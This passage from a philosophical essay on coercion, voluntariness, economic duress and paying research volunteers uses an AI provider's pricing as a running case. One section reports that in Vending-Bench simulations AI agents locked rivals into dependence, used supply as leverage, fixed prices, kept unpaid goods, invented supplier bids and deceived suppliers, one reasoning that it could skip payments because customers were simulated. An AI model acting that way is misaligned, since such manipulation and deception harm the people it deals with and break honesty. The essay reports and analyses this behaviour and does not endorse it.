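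Suppose the provider lawfully charges 30 a year at first, 10 below its own cost, hoping the clinic will let its staff go. It loses 30 over three years and recovers that within three months of raising the price to 170. The clinic pays 70 a year less than its staff cost for the first three years and 70 a year more after that, so it isn't worse off overall until the seventh year. If the low price violated no right, Wertheimer would call the later proposal to charge 170 an offer.

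In a similar case from Zimmerman, a man quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price. Zimmerman was inclined to call this coercion. If an accident had instead destroyed everyone else's penicillin, he thought the man would only be exploiting the patient by charging the same price. He also compared two prosecutors who charge a suspect with trafficking heroin and later offer him a plea to a lesser charge. One believes he can prove trafficking and thinks of the deal only after bringing the charge. The other knows his case is weak and brings the charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thought only the second made a coercive offer, although he wasn't sure that intention always matters.

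The provider's plan resembles the second prosecutor's. However, the clinic could have kept its staff throughout those three years, whereas the patient could do nothing about the penicillin. Tempting someone to give up an alternative is a weaker form of prevention than taking it away, if it is prevention at all. The case for calling the provider's plan coercive is stronger if the provider hid it, because the clinic then had no reason to keep its staff.

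Suppose instead that the provider has a better product. It charges 70 from the start, makes a profit, and doesn't plan for the clinic to become dependent. The clinic's staff gradually leave because they have little to do. This is closer to the accident with the penicillin, so on Zimmerman's account the provider may exploit the clinic but doesn't coerce it. That could change, despite the innocent start, if the provider later stopped the dependent clinic from taking its records elsewhere. The provider would then be like the slave owner who did not do the enslaving but prevents escape.

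The clinic's managers see the forecast that doing without the provider will cost 300 in three years, but they sign anyway because they want the savings. They save 30 a year, or 90 in total, and then lose that amount within sixteen months at the new price. The provider has not blocked any of the clinic's options or violated its rights, so Zimmerman and Wertheimer would both call its proposal an offer. But although the managers accepted a risk, they did not thereby agree to whatever price the provider might later ask.

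### AI agents that supply their rivals

A provider that planned the clinic's dependence might send the same bill as one that merely sold a good product. Outsiders can rarely tell which is which because they can't see the seller's intent. But AI models often write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can read it, although it may not reveal everything that influences a model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents as business managers, has published some of this reasoning.

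In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location, and according to TechFeed they can email one another, trade goods and transfer money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview quotes the instructions, which tell each agent to maximise its profits relative to its competitors' and warn that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating".

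An early case from February 2026 resembles B's position on the island. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sold KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup to competitors desperate for stock. On Zimmerman's account, Opus 4.6 exploited these competitors but did not coerce them, if it hadn't caused their shortage.

In a round against Opus 4.6 and another Claude model, an earlier version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that it hadn't paid for. The formal consent rule would forbid keeping the shipment, but not selling to a willing rival or refusing to go on selling. Anthropic doesn't report whether the competitor could have bought its stock elsewhere, which Zimmerman would need to know. Anthropic says it expected the final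 version of the model to behave somewhat better, but Andon Labs didn't test that version.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with rivals, but found no case of it using supplies as leverage. The next model, Claude Fable 5, returned to that tactic. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its plan to profit from a competitor by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is the same lawful plan as in the clinic's case, but here the model put its intention in writing.

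There is little evidence about how often this happens. Fable 5 played five Arena runs and finished behind both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so whatever it gained from such plans wasn't enough to win. It was the only model to propose price-fixing in those runs. In other simulations, Andon Labs found that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

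In later rounds, models misbehaved in other ways. TechFeed reported that in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with rival agents. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported average balances over four games of $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models deceived suppliers, though none colluded.

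The victims in the Arena were other AI agents, and in the July round the agents knew this. Fable 5 also knew it was in a simulation, and at one point reasoned that it could skip paying customers what it owed them because they were "part of the simulation anyway". A person told to win a business game might also corner a rival's supplies, but wouldn't necessarily do that to a real shopkeeper. The tests therefore show that some models can think of creating dependence and using it without anyone suggesting the tactic, but not how often a model would do this to a human customer.

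A newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real money but can't settle that yet. Three newer models started fifteen businesses with $1,000 each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales, so it had no customers who could have come to depend on it.

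## Consent when every alternative is bad

The worker on Zimmerman's island had been kidnapped. If a storm had washed him ashore instead, he would need the factory job just as badly, but nobody would have wronged or threatened him. Philosophers disagree about whether he would then be taking the job voluntarily. Some think need alone can make a choice non-voluntary, while others think only wrongdoing can. Anyone who holds the first view has to explain why a dying patient can still validly consent to surgery.

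### Options that others had no right to remove

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick held that whether an action is voluntary depends on what limits the person's alternatives. If nature limits them, the action is still voluntary, so someone can voluntarily walk to a place he would rather fly to unaided. If other people's actions limit them, whether the action is voluntary depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did.

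Nozick imagined twenty-six women and twenty-six men who want to marry and agree on how to rank the other sex as partners. The top pair choose each other, so the next pair can't have the partners they would most like, and so on down to the last two, who can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought even they marry voluntarily, because everyone above them was entitled to choose someone else. He applied the same reasoning to a worker who must take a job or starve. On his view, the worker chooses voluntarily if everyone whose choices shaped his options acted voluntarily and within their rights. We check whether they did by starting with the first person to choose and working down to the worker.

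Nozick's test explains why having fewer options than other people isn't in itself a grievance. But suppose two farmers lose their land, one to a flood and the other to a swindler, and both take the same job in a mine to avoid starving. On Nozick's test, only the swindled farmer takes the job non-voluntarily, although both face the same choice and make it for the same reason. The test also seems to count too many choices as non-voluntary. If an arsonist burns down one of a town's three bakeries, he has no right to reduce the customers' options, but they still buy their bread voluntarily from the remaining bakeries.

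The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a rights-based definition of being forced has an absurd result. If the state is right to imprison a criminal, the definition implies that nobody is forcing him to be in prison. Anderson uses the case of the policeman and the robber to make a similar point about coercion.

### The desert city and the fenced city

In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), Serena Olsaretti argued that libertarian defences of an unregulated market rely on a definition of voluntariness like Nozick's. Her own definition doesn't refer to rights, and counts a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because the alternatives she believes she has are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is objective, and Olsaretti suggests that it concerns well-being, so going without food, water or shelter is unacceptable, but going without champagne is acceptable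 even for someone who thinks nothing else is fit to drink.

She illustrates the definition with two cities. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She would like to leave but stays because she would die on the journey. Nobody prevents her from going, so she is free to leave, but her choice to stay is non-voluntary. Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by a wire fence she couldn't get through. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because the fence isn't her reason for staying. By the same reasoning, a worker who would starve without her job still works voluntarily if she would have chosen the job anyway.

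Olsaretti compared a worker whose alternative is unemployment with a man who hands over his money at gunpoint. In a hostile review, *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, Anthony de Jasay complained that on her view someone can be forced without anyone forcing them. Her view does allow this, but people also say that a storm forced a ship into port. The objection would be stronger if Olsaretti thought that someone must have wronged Daisy.

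Her standard is also fairly demanding. The clinic would still gain overall without its provider, so its alternative is expensive but not obviously unacceptable. If it can find the 300 a year, its agreement to pay 170 is voluntary by her definition. If the expense would close the clinic and leave patients without care, the agreement might not be voluntary.

### Beliefs, morals and a job with pesticides

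Two bank robberies show how much the definition depends on what people believe. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) describes a manager, Hilda, who opens the safe because she thinks the robber's gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could have refused safely, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Grace, another manager, hears about this and assumes the gun is empty when the robber comes to her. It is loaded, but she acts voluntarily because she opens the safe out of dislike for her employers. Colburn concludes that people need to know about their acceptable options as well as have them. The clinic's managers might likewise sign non-voluntarily if they didn't know that another firm could take over the records, even if a phone call would have told them.

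Colburn also limits what counts as an unacceptable alternative. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond jumps in because no other course is acceptable. If that made the rescue non-voluntary, he would deserve no credit for it. Colburn therefore counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing, or people whose well-being she treats as her own, and the harm is more than we could reasonably expect someone to bear. Each alternative must also be bad enough in itself, so a poor option doesn't become unacceptable just because a far better one becomes available.

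The restriction creates a problem in the case of Carlos, who takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. He acts non-voluntarily. Colburn accepts that Carlos would take the job voluntarily if he could also grow coca for the drug trade in good conditions, but refused because he thought it was wrong. Colburn adds that Carlos would deserve praise for refusing, and that there may be other reasons to improve his working conditions or to treat him if he falls ill.

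Olsaretti (2008) replied in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that the moral character of options can affect voluntariness. She accepted the point about beliefs but not the restriction. She seems right about Carlos. It would be odd if he had to bear more of the cost of his illness because he refused to take part in a crime. Her account still lets us praise the swimmer, because it is about who should bear the costs of a choice. He might deserve both praise for the rescue and compensation for a watch he ruined in the pond. Colburn thought this didn't show that the rescue was non-voluntary, since we might simply believe in compensating people for what they lose by doing their duty.

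### Forced to do the sensible thing

Cohen held that choosing a deal for good reason doesn't show that a person wasn't forced into it. People who defend hard bargains often point to the weaker party's choice and her good reason for it, but someone who gives a robber her wallet also chooses to, for an excellent reason. She must even be free to do it, since nobody can force her to do what she isn't able to do. Cohen quoted with approval Marx's remark that the worker is free to sell his labour for exactly as long as he is forced to sell it.

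In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen compared workers with slaves. The law in a modern capitalist state gives everyone the right to work for no one, but only some people can afford to use it. The rest, he thought, are forced to work for some person or group, though not for any particular one. A history of market transactions produced their situation, and Nozick would agree that they were forced only if someone in that history had acted wrongly.

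Cohen also noticed that each member of a group can have a way out that the group lacks. He imagined ten people locked in together with a single key, which will let out only the person who takes it. Each of them could leave, provided the others don't. The provider's customers may be in a similar position. One clinic could perhaps hire the few people who still know how to keep records by hand, but several hundred clinics couldn't all hire them. Looking at the customers one at a time would make them seem less dependent than they are.

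### Consent that counts anyway

A man will die unless a surgeon operates, and he agrees because he doesn't want to die. On Olsaretti's definition his choice is non-voluntary, but it is clearly permissible for the surgeon to operate. So valid consent can't require voluntariness in her sense, although it may require it in some other sense. This isn't a problem for her definition, which she offered to settle who should bear the consequences of a choice. The patient's consent can make the operation permissible without settling what he should pay for it.

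Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, quote Alan Wertheimer's explanation of why consent counts even when every alternative is bad. We hope never to have cancer or come close to starving, but if we did, we would want to be able to authorise surgery or accept an unattractive job. Taking away someone's power to agree would only make her situation worse. The argument shows that desperate people need the power to make binding agreements, but not that they should be bound by whatever terms they accept. The law of salvage, for instance, lets the captain of a ship in distress agree to pay for rescue but allows courts to reduce the price.

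Refusing to enforce non-voluntary agreements could be very harmful. Libertarians believe that the only enforceable obligations are duties to respect other people's rights and obligations taken on voluntarily. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, argues that if they also accepted Olsaretti's definition, they couldn't enforce a contract that someone signed because she saw no acceptable alternative. That would include contracts between two very poor people, and lenders would have little reason to lend to either of them. Bornschein cites the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who attribute the high interest that poor borrowers pay in developing countries to the lack of cheap and reliable contract enforcement. Workers could lose too, because if people with no other job open to them won a union contract with better pay and compulsory dues, nobody could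 make them pay the dues.

Olsaretti could reply that only some of these agreements are unjust. Gordon Barnes described a guide who meets a lost traveller in the desert and lets him follow her out. He has no alternative, but she does him no injustice. Olsaretti contrasted this with a guide who will lead him out only if he agrees to work for her at subsistence wages for ten years. She argued that this guide intentionally and avoidably contributes to forcing his choice. Bornschein answers that the traveller's choice is forced by his being lost, which the guide didn't cause. He is right about the cause, but the guide did choose the terms. Olsaretti's complaint is convincing mainly because those terms are so bad, so it looks like a complaint about unfairness.

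Sometimes the pressure comes from a threat by someone outside the deal. A loan shark threatens to break a man's legs unless he pays by Friday. The man sells his van at a fair price to a neighbour, who knows nothing about the threat. Nozick would have to call the sale non-voluntary because the loan shark had no right to make the threat, and Olsaretti would have to because the man sold the van to avoid something unacceptable. But the neighbour can surely keep the van. If buyers couldn't rely on such sales, people in the man's position would find it harder to raise money.

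Suppose a husband threatens to beat his wife unless she has cosmetic surgery, and she signs the consent form. Kiener holds that coerced consent to a medical procedure is invalid, and a surgeon who knew about the threat should not operate. Wertheimer's argument can't explain the difference by itself, because the wife might also prefer to have the power to consent if the alternative is a beating. The purpose of the threat seems to matter more. The loan shark wanted money and didn't care how the man raised it, but the husband wanted this particular consent, and treating it as valid would give him what he made the threat to get.

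### Blocking desperate exchanges

A society may have reason to forbid a bargain even if the consent behind it is valid. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that every society blocks some exchanges. Typical examples, according to merjet46's blog summary *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), are bans on selling human beings, votes or official decisions, and on buying one's way out of jury duty or military service.

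Walzer's list also included desperate exchanges, trades people make as a last resort. He had in mind laws on minimum wages, working hours and safety, which stop workers from underbidding one another below a certain level. He admitted that people will always argue about what counts as desperate. His case for these laws doesn't require showing that a particular worker's consent was defective. He saw the laws as a milder form of the ban on slavery, which also limits what people may agree to.

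A ban may take away what a desperate person considers her best option, depending on how the other side responds. An employer who still needs workers may pay the legal minimum, in which case the law has improved their bargain. If he can't afford it, the job disappears, and Bornschein points out that on a strict libertarian view there would be no public safety net to fall back on. The case for blocking desperate exchanges is therefore much stronger where people have something else to live on. Similarly, a rule that forbade the provider to charge more than 70 would help the clinic only if the provider kept serving it.

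### Does property itself coerce?

The writers discussed so far all assume that a worker who faces only hunger faces no threat. The American legal theorist Robert Hale disputed this in 1923. A property right is a right to keep other people out, and the state backs it with force. If a hungry man takes food without paying, the police will stop him. Because property restricts what everyone else can do, Hale concluded that it and the markets built on it are coercive throughout.

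Matt Zwolinski's article *Are Markets Coercive?*, published in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* in May 2026, replies that Hale's reasoning would apply to bodies as well. The state also enforces each person's right to stop others from cutting her open, so someone who won't donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who will die without it. If coercion is everywhere, the word can't help us pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism.

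Zwolinski is just as critical of libertarians who define voluntary exchange as non-coercive. They can't use coercion to explain why competition is better than monopoly, since by their definition neither involves any. He proposes to identify coercion without appeal to rights, and then to ask how serious it is. In his view, markets are coercive because property restricts people's options and is enforced by the state. How much this matters depends on what alternatives people have, whether their vital interests are at stake, and how widely power is spread. A competitive market with a decent safety net often does well on these measures, while a company town, where one firm employs nearly everyone, does badly.

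This graded account fits the clinic better than a yes-or-no verdict, because Zwolinski can say that the clinic's position became more worrying as its staff left, even if the provider never violated a right. But his three measures don't obviously solve the kidney case. If only one person is a match, the patient has no alternative, his life is at stake, and the potential donor has all the power. Most people would still deny that her refusal to donate is serious coercion, probably because they think she has a right to her kidney. A graded account also doesn't settle when a court should set a contract aside, and a court has to decide one way or the other.

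### Economic duress

Contract law calls this kind of pressure economic duress, and a contract made under it is voidable, so the pressured party may cancel it. In the United States, Kiener and Patterson explain, she must show that the other side made a threat or did something similar, that this was improper, and that it left her with no reasonable alternative. Hard circumstances alone aren't enough. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), a court considered the sale of a painting by owners who were trying to secure their safety. It accepted that they had been under great pressure but upheld the sale because the other side hadn't caused that pressure.

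Even someone at gunpoint weighs her options and decides, so duress can't literally deprive people of their free will, as courts have sometimes said it does. The amount of pressure doesn't determine whether consent is valid either, as two cases from Tom Dougherty show. In one, a customer tells a nightclub owner that unless she lets him into the VIP area he will stop coming, which would lose the club $1,000. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours, which would lose it the same amount. The club is short of money, and the owner lets him in both times. Dougherty thinks her consent is valid in the first case and invalid in the second, and Kiener and Patterson say the same of a contract.

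Cases are harder to decide when someone threatens to do what the law allows. The UK Supreme Court decided such a case, and its facts, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) describes them, closely resemble the clinic's. The agency Times Travel sold almost nothing but tickets to and from Pakistan, and Pakistan International Airlines was the only airline operating those flights. The airline could end their arrangement at a month's notice. During a dispute over unpaid commission, it gave notice, cut the agency's supply of tickets, and offered a new contract that required the agency to give up its claim. Times Travel signed and later sued to undo the agreement.

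According to the Law Gazette, the only issue in the appeal was whether the airline's threat was illegitimate. The court ruled that it wasn't. Scottish Legal News' *Travel agent loses Supreme Court appeal alleging lawful economic duress* quotes Lord Hodge, who gave the main judgment, as saying that even a monopoly supplier "can impose onerous terms" as a condition of doing business. He noted that nobody had shown the airline used reprehensible means to make the agency more vulnerable. The UK Supreme Court's press summary explains that lawful threats will rarely amount to duress in commerce, because English law has no general principle of good faith in contracting and no doctrine of unequal bargaining power.

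Lord Burrows agreed that Times Travel should lose but proposed a different test. According to Hausfeld's *Supreme Court curtails the scope of economic duress*, he would have found duress if the airline had both deliberately created or increased the agency's vulnerability and demanded in bad faith that it drop its claim for commission. The airline genuinely believed that it didn't owe the commission, so its demand wasn't in bad faith. Lord Hodge wrote in his judgment (published by The National Archives) that the duress claim would have failed even if the demand had been in bad faith.

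Burrows's test gives legal weight to who put the weaker party in its position, which is also what distinguishes Zimmerman's two factory owners. But the test wouldn't help a clinic whose contract had ended, even if the provider had planned its dependence from the start, because the provider is asking for more money under a new contract without asking the clinic to give up any existing claim. If the provider threatened to cut off the service in the middle of a fixed-price contract, the threat would be unlawful and the clinic would have a much better case.

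Kiener and Patterson suggest that duress is about the party applying the pressure. If that party breaks the norms for how people may seek one another's consent, it disqualifies itself from claiming rights under the contract. They take the idea partly from Samuel Pufendorf, an early modern theorist of contract, and partly from Stephen Darwall, a contemporary philosopher who studies the standing people need to make demands of each other.

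This explains why the neighbour can keep the van, since he put no pressure on the seller. It also explains why duress makes a contract voidable rather than void. The nightclub owner can still insist on the deal, although her customer has lost his standing to do so. The proposal is less helpful when people dispute the norms themselves. Owner B on the island knowingly profits from a kidnapping that someone else committed, and we would have to decide whether that is a permissible way to seek consent before we could say whether B may hold the victim to the contract. The same is true of the provider that priced below cost, hoping the clinic would let its staff go. The provider that forged notices to the staff is an easier case, because it caused the clinic's need by fraud and could hardly insist on being paid 170 for meeting it.

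## Whether an offer can be too attractive

The starving worker and the clinic without staff accept hard terms because refusing would be bad for them. People who oversee medical research also worry about offers that are too good. A student who would normally avoid an untested drug might stop thinking about the side effects and join a trial when offered several thousand dollars. An offer so attractive that it distorts judgment is called an undue inducement or, in official documents, undue influence.

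Nobody threatens the student, so this isn't coercion. It also isn't exploitation in the usual sense, because the complaint is that she is offered too much rather than too little.

### The rules on paying volunteers

The American wording dates from 1979, when a national commission set out principles for research on human beings in *The Belmont Report*. The report defines coercion as an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance. Undue influence occurs through "an offer of an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" or a similar overture. An inducement that is normally acceptable may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. The commission gave no test for any of the four adjectives. One of its examples of undue influence is threatening to withdraw health services that a person is entitled to, which Nozick and Wertheimer would both call a threat.

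Federal regulations (eCFR) require researchers to seek consent in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". Review committees check this before a study begins. FDA's *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* (2018) says that paying participants is common and generally acceptable, but that committees shouldn't count the payment as a benefit when weighing a study's risks. Otherwise a sponsor could get a dangerous study approved by paying participants more. The guidance also says payment should build up as a study goes on, with at most a small bonus for finishing, so that money doesn't keep people in a study they would otherwise leave.

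### Emanuel's argument

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks that charges of undue inducement in clinical research are almost always mistaken. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An offer is an undue inducement only if it is excessive, leads someone to judge badly, and so gets her to do something seriously against her interests.
2. A committee may approve a study only if its risks are reasonable, leaving payment aside.
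3. Joining a study with reasonable risks isn't seriously against a person's interests, even if she joins for the money and thinks badly about it.
4. So payment for joining a properly approved study can't be an undue inducement.

If a committee approves a study that is too dangerous, Emanuel blames the committee, not the payment. If the fee were cut, the volunteers who still joined would face the same danger for less money.

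The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second is simply what the rules require. The replies attack the first and the third.

One reply is that risks differ between people. A drug that gives some volunteers a slight tremor for a month is a minor problem for most of them, but not for a violinist with an audition. An advisory committee to HHS accepted this point in its 2019 recommendations, because reviewers approve a study for a whole population and can't ensure that it suits everyone who enrols. The committee expects the consent process to help people like the violinist see that they should decline. It worries about payments that seem likely to stop people from thinking properly about a study's risks and burdens, whether or not harm follows. This view drops the requirement of harm from Emanuel's first premise and leaves an empirical question about how money affects people's thinking.

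A second reply is that the risks may not be reasonable for people whom a study excludes for their own safety. Someone with a heart condition may hide it to get the fee, and *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* adds that volunteers may join several studies at once. But capping the payment may not help. In a randomised survey experiment described in Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, payment led more people to lie about their eligibility, but the amount made no difference. Medical tests and a shared register of volunteers would probably protect these volunteers better.

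Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, treat undue influence as corruption, not coercion. A juror who takes a bribe faces no threat and may understand the deal perfectly, but his verdict shouldn't depend on money. Similarly, a large fee might persuade someone to join a harmless study that she objects to on religious grounds. Emanuel's first premise can't explain what is wrong with that. The reply applies to few cases, though, because most volunteers have no such objection. It also gives only limited support to a cap on fees. A lower fee would persuade fewer objectors, but those it did persuade would be setting aside the same objection for less money.

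Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this reply in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*. They describe someone who strongly prefers not to take part, perhaps because she distrusts the researchers, but cannot resist the money. In their view, her decision is involuntary, however safe the study is, if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she made it. They suggest regret and dropout rates as rough signs of this. For now, they would limit incentives to 100 euros, on top of expenses and compensation for people's time.

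Their description fits two different women. One is dazzled by the money and later can't understand why she agreed. The other needs it for the rent and would reluctantly make the same choice again. On Olsaretti's definition, the second woman's choice may well be non-voluntary because her alternatives are so bad, but a smaller fee would not improve them. The cap makes sense only for the first woman, and Al and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence about how many people are like her.

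### What payment does to judgment

*Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments in which people offered more money paid more attention to risk, contrary to the worry that money blinds people to it. The main procedure was magnetic stimulation of the brain, which few people know much about. According to Relias Media's *High pay*, participants in the second experiment believed that researchers were really recruiting them. They could read as many pages about the study as they liked before deciding, and spent about three and a half minutes reading when the fee was $1,000, compared with one minute when it was $25. Higher pay made people more willing to join, but it also made them think the study was riskier, apparently because they took the fee as a sign of danger. Readers of a *New York Times* science blog and residents of various Pittsburgh neighbourhoods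 judged the risks similarly.

Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau (2014), in *Does incentivising pill-taking ‘crowd out’ risk-information processing?*, offered 275 people nothing, £25 or £1,000 to take an invented memory pill. Average reading time rose with the fee, from 38 seconds to 67 and then 304, but among people who also had to memorise five digits, it fell from 133 seconds with no fee to 49 with the highest. It is hard to see how distraction could explain this fall, because as the paper describes the procedure, participants saw the digits only after they had read about the pill. Neither the fee nor the digits clearly changed what people knew about the side effects or how risky they thought the pill was.

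Better evidence comes from patients deciding whether to join real trials. Between 2017 and 2019, Scott Halpern and colleagues randomly varied the payment offered for joining two American trials, one on quitting smoking and the other on getting hospital patients to walk.

| Trial | No payment | Lower payment | Higher payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 people) | 21.8% agreed | 35.9% agreed ($200) | 47.1% agreed ($500) |
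| Walking (642 people) | 45.4% agreed | 48.1% agreed ($100) | 43.0% agreed ($300) |

Patients also rated the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. If money made them less sensitive to risk, these ratings should have mattered less to their decisions as the payment rose. The researchers ruled out any sizeable effect of this kind in both trials. Payment also did not significantly change how long patients spent reading about risks or how well they understood the trial. In the smoking trial, money more than doubled enrolment without any sign of distorted judgment. However, neither trial sounds very dangerous, and a fee of several thousand dollars for testing a new drug might affect judgment differently.

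*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) provides evidence that money can bias people's thinking. Ambuehl offered American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Before deciding, 400 of them chose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. The higher fee raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%, and the share of offers accepted from 38% to 71%. In a control group with no videos, the share of offers accepted rose less, from 36% to 59%, although the difference between the two increases could have been due to chance.

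A bias towards encouraging information can be sensible. Someone offered $3 has little to gain by accepting and may find the insects disgusting, so she should look mainly for reasons to refuse. At $30, she would lose more by refusing by mistake, so it makes sense to look harder for reasons to accept.

Ambuehl tested whether students had chosen badly by having them see, touch and smell the insects after deciding, then asking the lowest sum they would accept to eat them. Someone who had agreed for $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

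Ambuehl then asked whether anyone could have good reason to allow the deal at $3 but ban it at $30. Let g be the students' average gain at a given fee, L their average loss, and α the weight that a regulator gives to losses, leaving 1 − α for gains. Allowing the deal is better than banning it if (1 − α)g > αL, which means that

α < g / (g + L)

This limit was 0.183 at $3 and 0.915 at $30. A regulator would favour a cap only if their α were both below 0.183 and above 0.915, which is impossible. These limits imply that losses were more than four times the gains at $3, but less than a tenth of the gains at $30. Correcting for noisy answers and for any effect of the fee or video on the sums students later asked for changed the limits to 0 and 0.618, which still rules out a cap. Someone who cares enough about losses might ban the deal altogether, but couldn't justify allowing it only at low pay.

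In a second experiment, 58 people in Germany decided whether to risk losing €100 for a payment of €20 to €80. They first chose between a bold adviser, who tended to recommend the gamble, and a cautious one. Raising the payment from €30 or less to €70 or more increased the share choosing the bold adviser from 29.7% to 47.4%. This time higher payments also distorted beliefs, raising the average estimate of the chance of avoiding the loss from 48.9% to 56.6%, although the correct figure was 50% in both cases. The results still did not support a cap on payments, and neither did a version Ambuehl ran with lower stakes and any loss delayed by three months.

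Both experiments used mostly young, educated people. In *Who Opts In*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) expect that the effect of payment on which information people seek depends on how easily they can gather and process it. Higher pay might therefore do more harm to people who find this difficult.

### Paying too little and paying too much

*Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes a dilemma for researchers in Kenya. If they pay too little, they risk exploiting people who have few other ways to earn cash, and sponsors may choose poor places because low payments are enough to attract volunteers there. But if researchers pay more, the offer may become hard to refuse.

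A single payment could be both unfairly low and large enough to distort judgment. Forty dollars might be far too little for two weeks in a research ward, yet enough to stop a destitute man from thinking about the risks. Raising the payment would make the deal fairer, and this creates a dilemma only if larger sums distort judgment more. The experiments give little reason to think they do at the amounts they tested. The dilemma also seems mostly illusory because researchers can pay a fair amount and deal with poor judgment separately, by explaining the risks better and giving people more time to decide.

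Many specialists now think underpayment is the bigger problem. *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (Abadie, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), an open letter with 64 signatories, argues that low pay leaves early drug trials to the people who need money most. It quotes the director of the federal office that oversees research on human subjects, who said in 2022 that payment "almost never" amounts to undue influence.

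Al and colleagues think a cap on incentives exploits nobody, because participants are owed fair compensation for their time and trouble but not an extra sum meant only to persuade them. This answers the charge of exploitation if the compensation is fair. But the cap doesn't remove the temptation, because compensation may itself work as an incentive for someone with no income, as the advisory committee to HHS noted. Protecting that person from tempting sums would mean cutting her fair pay too.

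Al and colleagues also fear that high incentives would shift even more of the burden of research onto the poor, who already make up most professional volunteers. This concern about justice could be right even if every volunteer judged the risks perfectly. In Halpern's trials, payment did not have a noticeably stronger effect on poorer patients. In a reanalysis, *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) linked payment to smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. But healthy people who volunteer for a living may respond differently.

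### A free service with a later cost

An AI service that is free at first can look like an undue inducement. Suppose the clinic's provider had charged nothing for three years and 170 a year after that, while the clinic's own staff would have cost 100 a year. The clinic would have saved 300 in the first three years, but over ten years it would have paid 1,190 instead of 1,000.

If the managers signed because they didn't know that the price would rise or that their staff would leave, nothing distorted their judgment. They reasoned well from incomplete information. The offer would be an undue inducement only if they understood the forecast but were so taken with the free years that they ignored it. One test is whether they would have accepted the same total in equal payments of 119 a year. If they would have refused because their staff cost only 100, the free start is probably why they signed.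 Even that wouldn't prove that they judged badly, because a clinic short of cash has good reason to pay later.

The experiments suggest that missing information is more likely to be the problem. Participants in the payment studies could read about the risks before deciding, and the results gave no reason to cap the payment, even when any loss was delayed by three months. But a clinic loses its staff over years and may never face one clear decision to let them go. A low price could also make people less careful. Cryder warned that volunteers may take low pay as a sign of low risk, and customers might assume that a free service has no serious drawbacks, though this is only a guess because the research was about medical studies.

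Emanuel's argument can't reassure the clinic, because it relies on a committee having already found the risks reasonable. No such committee normally reviews an AI service before a customer signs up. A person who uses a free AI assistant for all her letters probably hasn't seen a forecast either.

The research rules do offer a model for what a provider should disclose. *The Belmont Report* forbids researchers to withhold information about risks to win cooperation. Where appropriate, the federal regulations also require researchers to tell participants about any additional costs, the consequences of withdrawing and how to withdraw in an orderly way, and to promise to pass on important new findings. A provider following these rules would warn the clinic that customers' staff tend to leave, that doing without the service could later cost 300 a year, and that the price may rise. It would also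 explain how the clinic could get its records back, and update the warning as it learned more.

But a provider can't disclose a future price that it hasn't chosen. It can only tell the clinic that it will be free to choose one, and the clinic can then ask for a limit on later prices in the first contract. Such a limit would protect the clinic better than a ban on free trials. Under a ban, the clinic would lose its early savings and still face whatever price the provider later set, unless the ban made the service so expensive at the start that the clinic kept its staff.

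## Unfair deals that benefit both sides

It isn't obvious what limit on later prices would be fair. When the clinic renews at 170, it and the provider gain the same amount. Anyone who calls that price exploitative has to explain what is wrong with an equal split.

### Splitting the surplus

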